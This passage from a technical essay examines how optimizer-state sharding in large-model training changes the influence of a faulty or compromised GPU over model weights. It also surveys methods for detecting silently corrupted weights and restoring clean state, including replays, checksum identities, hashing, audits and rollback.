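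Sharding leaves only one master copy of each weight. If the GPU that holds it changes the weight once, all replicas compute their gradients at the wrong value, so training pushes the weight back. The learning rate limits how quickly this happens. In Llama 3, it fell from a peak of 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. If Adam moves a weight by one learning rate per step, removing an offset of 0.01 takes about 125 steps at the peak rate and 12,500 at the final rate. If the GPU rewrites the weight at every step, training never removes the offset.

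Extra copies of a weight also give little protection if nobody compares them, as with BLOOM's LayerNorm weights. The GPU that owns a weight therefore has more power over it than a GPU that holds a replica of the model, in the short run and for as long as the owner keeps interfering. This doesn't yet show that the owner has more power over the model as a whole, because it owns far fewer weights than a replica holds.

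#### Few weights fully, or many weights slightly

Suppose one GPU in the second phase of the Llama run shifts every weight it can overwrite by δ. With sharded optimizer state, it can overwrite the 25 million weights it owns. Without sharding, it could overwrite all 3.2 billion weights in its copy. Each GPU would then need about 51 GB of its 80 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, compared with about 13 GB when only the optimizer state is sharded. The table shows what happens in the other replicas if the weights act independently and have the quadratic loss from before.

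| | Replicated optimizer state | Sharded optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that shift in the other replicas | 3.2 billion | 25 million |
| Size of each shift | δ/128 | δ |
| Sum of the shifts | 25 million · δ | 25 million · δ |
| Sum of the squared shifts | 190,000 · δ² | 25 million · δ² |

The total shift in the weights is the same in both layouts, because the replicated GPU reaches 128 times as many weights with a 128th of the effect on each. But a quadratic loss grows with the square of each shift, so the sharded GPU's more concentrated error increases the loss in the other replicas by 128 times as much. This is the strongest support for the claim that sharding gives one GPU more power, but it applies only at the start, because training then reduces the sharded error but not the replicated one.

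With sharding, a compromised GPU gains undiluted control of a small, fixed shard and keeps the diluted influence it would otherwise have on everything else. It still computes gradients for 3.2 billion weights and sends activations through its replica. It loses only the ability to keep a lasting offset in weights it doesn't own, because the next all-gather overwrites them.

### Three cases that complicate the trade

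#### The replica that writes the checkpoint

When a GPU holds replicated weights, its influence is no longer diluted once its copy is saved to the checkpoint. In the hypothetical Llama run with replicated optimizer state, a GPU in the replica that writes the checkpoint would save all 3.2 billion of its weights, and a restart would load them into all 128 replicas. That GPU would have undiluted control of 0.8% of the model, 128 times as much as a GPU controls when the optimizer state is sharded. With plain replication and no tensor or pipeline parallelism, the GPU that writes the checkpoint would control the whole model.

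Restarts are common. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. With each GPU performing 400 trillion operations per second, a step took roughly six seconds, so about 1,600 steps passed between interruptions. In the earlier example, weight decay needed about 33,000 steps to remove less than two thirds of an offset. At Meta's rate of interruption, a restart would usually erase the offset or copy it to every replica before weight decay removed most of it.

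Accidental faults can corrupt several checkpoints before anyone notices. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a defect that visibly disturbs the loss at one step in 10,000 corrupts at least ten checkpoints. A compromised GPU need not disturb the loss at all, so this estimate is of little use for predicting how many checkpoints an adversary could corrupt.

In a sharded run, no single GPU saves the checkpoint for the whole run. Each GPU in the Llama run saved its own state, which took between 1 MB and 4 GB. A master weight and the two running averages kept for it by the optimizer usually take 12 bytes, so 25 million weights take about 300 MB.

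Replicated runs can also split the saving of a checkpoint across GPUs. Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software, recommends PyTorch's distributed checkpointing even for plain data parallelism. Every process then writes a different piece of the model, so each GPU alone determines the contents of its piece at the next restart, just as a sharded owner does. The checkpoint may also combine pieces from copies that don't match.

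If one replica loads the checkpoint for all the others, as at Poolside, a compromised GPU in that replica could send them wrong values even if the checkpoint file is correct.

#### A GPU that relays other GPUs' sums

In a ring reduce-scatter, a GPU that alters partial sums can change more than its own share of the average. In the Llama run, it could change the average for all 3.2 billion weights, 128 times its own share, whether or not the run shards its optimizer state.

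A compromised GPU can alter the gradients for weights that other GPUs own, but it has less control over those weights than their owners do. Each owner passes the altered gradient through Adam, which limits the change in a weight to roughly one learning rate per step. At Llama's peak learning rate, a weight would move by about 0.008 in 100 steps, whereas its owner could set it to any value immediately.

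If the run sends updated weights around a ring, the same GPU can change them before they reach up to 126 other GPUs. The wrong working copies last until the next all-gather and never directly enter a checkpoint that saves master weights, but the gradients computed with them do affect the master weights. When most replicas compute with the wrong value, dilution gives hardly any protection.

So comparing a small shard to a small share of the average makes sense for a GPU that falsifies only its own numbers. The comparison fits better with in-switch reduction, which keeps partial sums away from the GPUs.

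#### A small shard that matters a lot

Some weights matter more than others, which a simple count ignores. In A.X K2, the routers have about 110 million weights, or 0.016% of the model, yet they decide which experts process each token. A GPU owns about 23 million weights outside the experts, more than ten times the 1.8 million in one layer's router.

How much of a layer's router one GPU owns depends on how the software divides the weights. If it lays them end to end and gives each GPU a continuous stretch, as in NVIDIA's example with 16 weights, one GPU could own the whole router. If it splits every matrix into blocks of rows, as FSDP2 does, each of the 64 GPUs in a stage would own four of the router's 256 rows. Each row produces the score for one expert, so a compromised GPU could directly change the scores of only four experts per layer. Each GPU owns the same number of weights in both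 cases.

The error also depends on the weight's input, because a layer's output changes by the offset times that input. Transformers often have what the *A.X K2 Technical Report* calls massive activations, a few hidden units whose values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest across successive layers. The same offset causes a correspondingly larger error in a weight that multiplies one of these units. SK Telecom added a gate after each normalisation layer to suppress these activations, with the aim of making training more stable and helping low-precision arithmetic. The gates probably also spread importance more evenly over the weights, though the team didn't test them for that purpose.

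The earlier calculation of a 128-fold difference in damage assumed equal curvature everywhere, so the difference could be far larger if the corrupted shard is critical, or far smaller if it is unimportant. When there are few critical weights, duplicating them takes little memory. For example, a second copy of the master weights and Adam averages for all of A.X K2's routers would take 1.3 GB across the whole run.

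### Experiments that compare layouts

*A characterization of soft-error sensitivity in data-parallel and model-parallel distributed deep learning* (*Journal of Parallel and Distributed Computing*, 2024) is the one study that directly compares layouts under corrupted weights. The researchers trained well-known deep learning models in PyTorch on two platforms, one that divided the data among the computing nodes and one that divided the layers. They flipped bits in checkpoint files to imitate hardware faults that produce wrong numbers without a crash.

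This technique comes from earlier work such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Understanding Soft Error Sensitivity of Deep Learning Models and Frameworks*, which compared different rates of bit flips against a clean run of 100 passes through the training data. It works well for measuring how training recovers from wrong weights, but it's a poor test of whether sharding gives one GPU more influence over the model, because data-parallel workers normally all load the same checkpoint. When they do, every replica starts with the same flipped bits, and no healthy copies remain to outweigh the bad one. The data-parallel runs then resemble a sharded run in which the GPU that owns a shard has corrupted it, or a replicated run that has just reloaded a checkpoint written by the bad copy. Even a large difference between the two platforms would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of one bad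 copy among many.

No one seems to have published an experiment on a large language model that keeps the fault the same and varies the layout. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, came close in one respect. They trained language models on 12 defective machines with tensor parallelism, data parallelism and ZeRO stage 1 together. All the faults were accidental, and each run used a single machine. The layout stayed the same while the team varied the training settings:

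| Peak learning rate | β₂ | Largest increase in final loss | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | One run diverged | 5 of 12 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% | 6 of 12 |

With the layout unchanged, the outcome ranged from no visible harm to a ruined run. The team attributes this range to differences in training stability, because the settings with the worst results also produced more loss spikes on healthy hardware. A β₂ of 0.999 may have contributed, since it makes errors in Adam's average of squared gradients last longer. When the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint after the warm-up phase, corruption did almost no harm even at the highest learning rate, where the largest increase was 0.05%. The timing of a corruption can therefore matter a great deal,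 whatever the layout.

Repeating these runs with different layouts on the same defective machines wouldn't isolate how layout affects the spread of errors. One machine made no errors with a hidden size of 1,024 but did with 2,048, so its errors depended on the calculation. Changing the layout changes the size of the matrix multiplications on each GPU, which could itself start or stop the errors. Injecting the same error under each layout would avoid this problem.

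## Detecting a corrupted shard and restoring a good one

A corrupted weight usually looks like an ordinary number. If a GPU stores 0.8 instead of 0.3, a detector can't identify the error from the 0.8 alone. It can compare the weight with another copy, repeat a calculation and compare the results, or check whether the run stays within its normal range.

Many detectors check calculations rather than stored weights. Suppose the input is 2 and the weight should be 0.3. If faulty arithmetic gives 1.6 instead of 0.6, repeating the multiplication on sound hardware exposes the error. But if the stored weight has been corrupted to 0.8, 1.6 is the correct product of 2 and 0.8, so repeating the multiplication gives the same result and doesn't reveal the corruption.

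### Comparing copies of a weight

Adept's checksums work only if engineers know which weights ought to be equal. In a tensor-parallel group, for example, the LayerNorm copies should match, while the slices of the large matrices should differ. TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, works out such rules automatically. It runs example programs that have no known bugs, records a hash of each weight along with its name and settings, and looks for relations that always hold under some condition. A run on only two GPUs was enough for it to find this rule:

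If two tensor-parallel GPUs hold a weight with the same name, and the software has not marked that weight as split, the hashes of the two copies must be equal.

In the example runs, only one pair of weights matched for every 38 that did not. TrainCheck searches for a condition that separates the matching pairs from the others, whereas a tool that kept only relations that usually hold would have discarded the relation between matching weights.

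The team reproduced 20 real errors that had given no clear warning. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the error's start, while detectors based on the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together found two. In the BLOOM-176B bug, the clipping first went wrong in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. TrainCheck also has rules that don't compare copies, such as one that an optimizer step must change the weights, and some of the 18 detections came from rules of this kind. Most of the errors were software bugs, and hardware and drivers caused only 14%.

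TrainCheck slowed five of nine test programs by 2% or less and the other four by 11% to 63%. The two it slowed most were toy models with very short steps. All nine were small, so these figures don't show how much the checks would slow a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

Comparing copies of a shard detects a wrong stored weight directly, whether it came from a bad update, a memory fault or a deliberate write. But like Adept's checksums, this method doesn't work when there is only one copy of the shard.

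One of the two errors that TrainCheck missed occurred while the software was assembling a checkpoint, so the saved data was wrong even though the weights in GPU memory were correct.

### Running two halves on the same data

SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, makes replicas comparable by temporarily giving them the same text. It starts when something looks wrong, such as a spike in the loss, and proceeds as follows:

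1. The run reloads the latest checkpoint and divides its replicas into two halves.
2. Both halves process the same batches.
3. Each half hashes the numbers that pass between its pipeline stages.
4. SDCHunter compares each hash with the one from the same place in the other half.

If the hashes agree up to the output of stage 5 and differ after stage 6, the fault is probably in one of the two groups of GPUs that ran stage 6. A third replay on spare machines can show which group is wrong. Engineers remove the suspect replica's machines and resume training, usually within an hour. SDCHunter then repeats the problem step on the removed machines and on healthy ones, hashing every intermediate result, to find the defective GPU.

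The search has two phases because detailed checking is slow. Hashing only the data that GPUs exchange adds 4.3% to the running time, while hashing after every layer adds 37% and hashing after every operation adds 684%. Close monitoring can also hide the fault. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors when the team monitored them closely, perhaps because monitoring changed the timing of their calculations.

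Healthy halves match only if the run is deterministic, as it was in Adept's investigation. ByteDance fixes the order of additions and the choice of algorithms during normal training as well as during replays, and measured a difference in step time of less than 0.01%. A smaller test job can't substitute for one at the original size, because when the team changed the number of GPUs, the loss changed more than it did because of a defective GPU.

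SDCHunter slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9% in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, and it has found 40 defective GPUs in production. It can't identify a fault if every half makes the same error. Independent defects are unlikely to cause this, but an adversary who controls several machines could.

OpGuard, the tool that found the embedding bug, also compares two runs from a shared checkpoint. It takes a short fingerprint of the inputs and outputs of each major operation and reports the first operation that differs. According to Zhou and colleagues, checking every operation makes training take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long, and skipping the most trusted operations reduces this to between 1.25 and 1.45 times. A lighter mode, which checks only some of the data that GPUs exchange, slows training by about 1% and can run continuously. It found 21 faulty machines that had passed their vendors' health checks.

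Replays can also miss a fault if they leave out the machine that causes it. In one case, a job on 1,024 machines failed but a replay on 512 did not, because the faulty machine was not among the 512.

### When the wrong weight is already in the checkpoint

Both halves of a replay load the same checkpoint. If that file contains a wrong weight, both calculate the same wrong activations and produce matching hashes, so comparing the hashes does not reveal the error. This is an inference from the design. Zheng and colleagues tested SDCHunter by changing the inputs and outputs of calculations during training, so their results do not cover this case.

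Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, and at step 1,200 a single error changes an owner's weight from 0.3 to 0.8. Training pulls the weight back by about the learning rate, 0.0003, at each step, so the checkpoint at step 1,500 contains about 0.71. If the loss spikes at step 1,700, the replay starts from step 1,500 and both halves load 0.71.

| When the weight changed | Does the GPU err again in the replay? | Hashes | Weight after the restart |
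|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1,200, before the checkpoint | No | Match | Wrong |
| Step 1,200, before the checkpoint | Yes | Differ | Wrong, though engineers remove the GPU |
| Step 1,600, after the checkpoint | No | Match | Correct |
| Step 1,600, after the checkpoint | Yes | Differ | Correct |

The hashes only test whether a GPU is making errors now, so they can match even when the weight in the checkpoint is corrupted. Finding the defective GPU doesn't repair the checkpoint. OpGuard also misses the corruption whenever its two runs start from a corrupted file.

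Engineers could check the step-1,500 file by replaying training from an older checkpoint. If training is deterministic, starting from step 1,000 and repeating the next 500 steps should reproduce the file bit for bit. Here the replay would produce a weight near 0.3 instead of 0.71, which would expose the error. It would also catch wrong gradients, which leave all the copies in agreement. Because the replay repeats 500 steps of training, engineers would probably run it only when they had a reason to suspect an error. They would also need to move each shard to a different GPU, in case the original one repeats its error.

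### Repeating a calculation

In the other large ByteDance study, Lei and colleagues found their 18 incidents with a detector called AEGIS. It uses two kinds of redundancy to check calculations throughout the run, rather than only after an alarm.

For matrix multiplication, it relies on an identity. If 1 is a column of ones, then

(AB)1 = A(B1).

The left side sums each row of the product AB. The right side sums each row of B first and then multiplies A by the result, which takes far less computation than repeating the full multiplication. In the example below, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

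| | Rows of AB | Row sums of AB | A times the row sums of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | (19, 22), (43, 50) | 41, 93 | 41, 93 |
| The GPU calculates 24 instead of 22 | (19, 24), (43, 50) | 43, 93 | 41, 93 |
| The stored weight 8 has become 9 | (19, 24), (43, 54) | 43, 97 | 43, 97 |

Both errors produce a 24 instead of a 22. The check catches the miscalculation but not the wrong weight, because both sides of the identity use the same corrupted B.

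Because of rounding, the two sides never agree exactly in BF16, and a real error can go unnoticed. GPUs add up the products in a matrix multiplication in 32 bits before rounding the result to 16, so AEGIS takes its sums from the 32-bit values. When the sums were taken from the rounded 16-bit results, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times as large to be equally detectable.

A similar identity holds for attention. In the backward pass, the gradient of the values is dV = PᵀdO, where dO is the gradient of the attention output and each row of P sums to 1. The column sums of dV and dO must therefore be equal. An earlier error that makes the rows of P sum to something else also breaks this equality.

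If the two sides differ by more than a threshold, AEGIS keeps the row and recalculates it later, while the GPU is waiting for other pipeline stages. It reports an error only if the new result is not bit-for-bit identical to the original.

Many runs already have the other kind of redundancy, because they save memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. AEGIS fingerprints both sets of activations, which should be identical. This found 12 of the 18 incidents, including the memory fault that error-correcting memory missed. A weight that changed between the two passes would also cause a mismatch. But if the weight was already wrong before the forward pass, both passes use the same wrong value and the fingerprints match.

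In production, AEGIS checked a sample of the matrix multiplications and attention operations, so it slowed training by only 0.86%. Checking all the matrix multiplications slowed training by about 2.4%. Lei and colleagues ran training ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. The vendor's tests found two of these machines. AEGIS found all eight, though none of its methods did so alone.

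The defect in one of these machines was confined to the matrix circuits of one of the GPU's many execution units. The wrong results formed a regular pattern, mostly in runs of four neighbouring numbers, which the team traced to that unit. The unit's vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

A check that repeats a calculation on the same circuits could miss a GPU that makes the same mistake every time, as a few of ByteDance's did. AEGIS partly covers this case by comparing the size of the mismatches across replicas and issuing a warning when one differs greatly from the others. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs whose faults the team could reproduce.

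AEGIS also doesn't cover standalone operations that treat each number separately. Adam's update is one of these, so AEGIS probably doesn't protect the step that writes the master weights. SpareTrain (ICLR 2026) repeats far more of the work by executing operations twice. It uses the existing recalculation of activations and idle GPU time to keep the overhead to 3–14%. But even repeating every operation only confirms that a GPU calculated correctly from the weights it has.

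### Checking the expected range

Most runs already record the loss and the gradient norm, so watching them costs almost nothing. A related method calculates limits for Adam's running averages and raises an alarm when one exceeds its limit. Zheng and colleagues compared these signals with SDCHunter:

| Method | Defective GPUs detected in production | Injected faults detected | Average delay, in steps | Overhead |
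|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25%, together with gradient norm | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 25%, together with loss | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on optimizer state | 50% | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |

SDCHunter's 100% in production probably reflects how the team chose the sample. All the percentages in that column correspond to whole numbers of GPUs out of 40, the number SDCHunter itself had found. The 91% for injected faults is a fairer estimate. In practice, SDCHunter also starts only after another sign of trouble. Most of the incidents that AEGIS found caused no visible failure, so SDCHunter might never have investigated them.

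A range check can in principle detect a wrong stored weight even when no correct copy exists, because it responds to the weight's effect on the model, but in practice that effect has to be large. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed from an unchanged run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

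A check on how far each weight moves would be much more sensitive. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam's update is at most about 1.2 times the learning rate, whatever the gradients are. (This leaves out the first few steps and weight decay, which adds very little.) At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight can move by about 0.00035 in a step. A jump from 0.3 to 0.8 is over 1,000 times too large, even though 0.8 is a normal weight. The owner would need to keep the previous value, at 4 bytes per weight. The check would miss a wrong update of normal size, and none of the detectors above uses it.

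### Hashing each shard between updates

To detect a change in a stored shard, a run can hash the shard right after each update and again just before its next use. Nothing should alter the master weights or Adam averages in between, so the two hashes should match. In the example, the owner would detect the change from 0.3 to 0.8 before the next all-gather spread the wrong value.

Hashing takes little time, because sharding gives each GPU little to hash. An H100 can read about 3 TB per second, so reading the 300 MB that each GPU owned in the second phase of the Llama 3 run would take a tenth of a millisecond. Computing the hash takes additional time, but a step lasted about six seconds, which leaves plenty of time for both.

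Saving the hash with each checkpoint lets the run check the file too. If the reloaded shard doesn't match the hash, the data changed after the update. This check should also catch errors that arise while the software assembles a checkpoint, like the one TrainCheck missed.

Hashing doesn't detect a wrong update, because the shard's owner hashes whatever it has calculated. The run therefore also has to repeat the update, preferably on another GPU, and compare the results. This covers the only step that should change the shard, while the hashes cover the time it is in storage.

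#### What the owner's own hash is worth

A matching hash from a suspect GPU is good evidence that its shard has no accidental memory fault. A random change has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of leaving a 64-bit hash the same. The match is weak evidence that the GPU is not compromised, because an attacker could make it hash other stored values or report a false hash.

The report still has some use if the GPU must send it to another machine immediately, because the GPU can't later change the record of what it stored. The report must contain a cryptographic hash, so that finding two sets of data with the same hash is practically impossible. The fast fingerprints in AEGIS and OpGuard are meant to detect accidental corruption and don't have this property.

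A trusted machine could then audit some of the updates. It would request the old shard, check it against the earlier hash, repeat the update and compare the result with the new hash. It would also need the averaged gradient from a source other than the owner. The audit is only meaningful if the machine picks the updates at random after the owners have reported their hashes.

An audit that checks 1% of updates has a 1% chance of catching a GPU that falsifies one update, but a 99.3% chance of catching one that falsifies 500. This suits sharded training reasonably well, because a GPU has to keep falsifying updates to maintain an offset in a weight that matters to the loss. The audit gives little protection for weights that hardly affect the loss, where a single change can last. It also doesn't check the averaged gradient, so it wouldn't detect an error in a replica's local gradient.

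### Rolling back

Once engineers have found the faulty GPU, they usually remove it and restart from a checkpoint. Lei and colleagues describe a run on around 10,000 GPUs in which a defective GPU made the loss and gradient norm spike. After the team removed the GPU and resumed, the spikes were gone.

The restored checkpoint has to come from before the first error, but an intermittent fault may go unnoticed for a long time. Zheng and colleagues estimate how many checkpoints a defect corrupts, depending on how often it visibly disturbs the loss. The last two columns give the overhead as a share of the whole training run.

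| Steps with a visible disturbance | Expected steps until one appears | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging by repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.51% | 290% |

If a defect appears once in 10,000 steps, finding the faulty GPU by ordinary repeated runs would take nearly three times as much computation as training the model. The team calls its estimates optimistic, and the last retraining figure looks too low. In the first three rows, the retraining figure is 0.01% plus 0.001% per step, which would make it about 10% in the last row.

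The counts in the table start from a visible disturbance, but the damage can start earlier. On one defective GPU, Zheng and colleagues recorded wrong values inside the model well before the loss changed. The last checkpoint before a spike may therefore already be corrupted, and a run that keeps only its two or three latest checkpoints may have no clean one left. Keeping an occasional older checkpoint reduces this risk with little overhead. If each checkpoint also has hashes from the time of the update, engineers can rule out files in which a shard changed in storage, but not those in which the update was calculated wrongly.

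These estimates cover only accidental faults. Against an adversary, rolling back helps only if engineers have also removed the compromised GPU, which could otherwise change the weights again.

### Copying from surviving GPUs

Several systems from 2026 avoid rolling back by using state still in GPU memory. In PHOENIX, a replacement machine copies its weights from another replica. Chen and Zhu's method repairs broken connections between GPUs so that a run with hybrid sharding can continue without reloading a checkpoint. Leto rebuilds lost memory pages from parity. All three deal with detected failures, such as a dead machine or a lost page. If a silent error is also present, recovery can erase it, leave it in place or make it worse.

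Suppose four servers each hold a full copy of the weights, and the copy on server 2 has an offset. If server 2 fails, replacing it removes the offset. If server 3 fails instead and its replacement copies the weights from a random remaining server, there is a one-in-three chance that it copies the offset too. If that happens, two copies are correct and two are wrong, so comparing them no longer shows which are correct.

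The run can avoid restoring from a corrupted copy by hashing all the surviving copies before the transfer. For example, if server 3 fails and the hashes from servers 1 and 4 match but server 2's differs, the run can copy from server 1 and repair server 2 at the same time. With only two servers, only one copy survives a failure, so the run has nothing to compare it with. Repairing a broken connection doesn't overwrite any weights, so an offset in them stays where it was.

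Parity behaves differently, because every surviving page contributes to the rebuilt one. In a simplified version, the parity of three numbers is their sum, and the run rebuilds a lost number by subtracting the other two from the parity. The table shows what happens when page C is lost:

| | A | B | C before the loss | Parity | C after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
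| B changes silently in memory | 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| A wrong update changes B | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 4 |

If a fault changes B in memory, the parity still reflects the old value, so rebuilding C from it produces a second wrong page. If a wrong update changes B, the system calculates the new parity from the wrong value, so it rebuilds C correctly but B stays wrong. The system can detect the memory fault by checking whether A, B and C still add up to the parity, but it has to do this before C is lost unless it keeps additional parity.

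With full sharding, each GPU holds the only copy of its shard's master weights, so without parity data or a separate backup, the run has to go back to a checkpoint. Copying from a peer also can't undo a wrong gradient, because the error has already reached every copy. Engineers then have to either roll back to a checkpoint from before the error or rely on further training to correct it.
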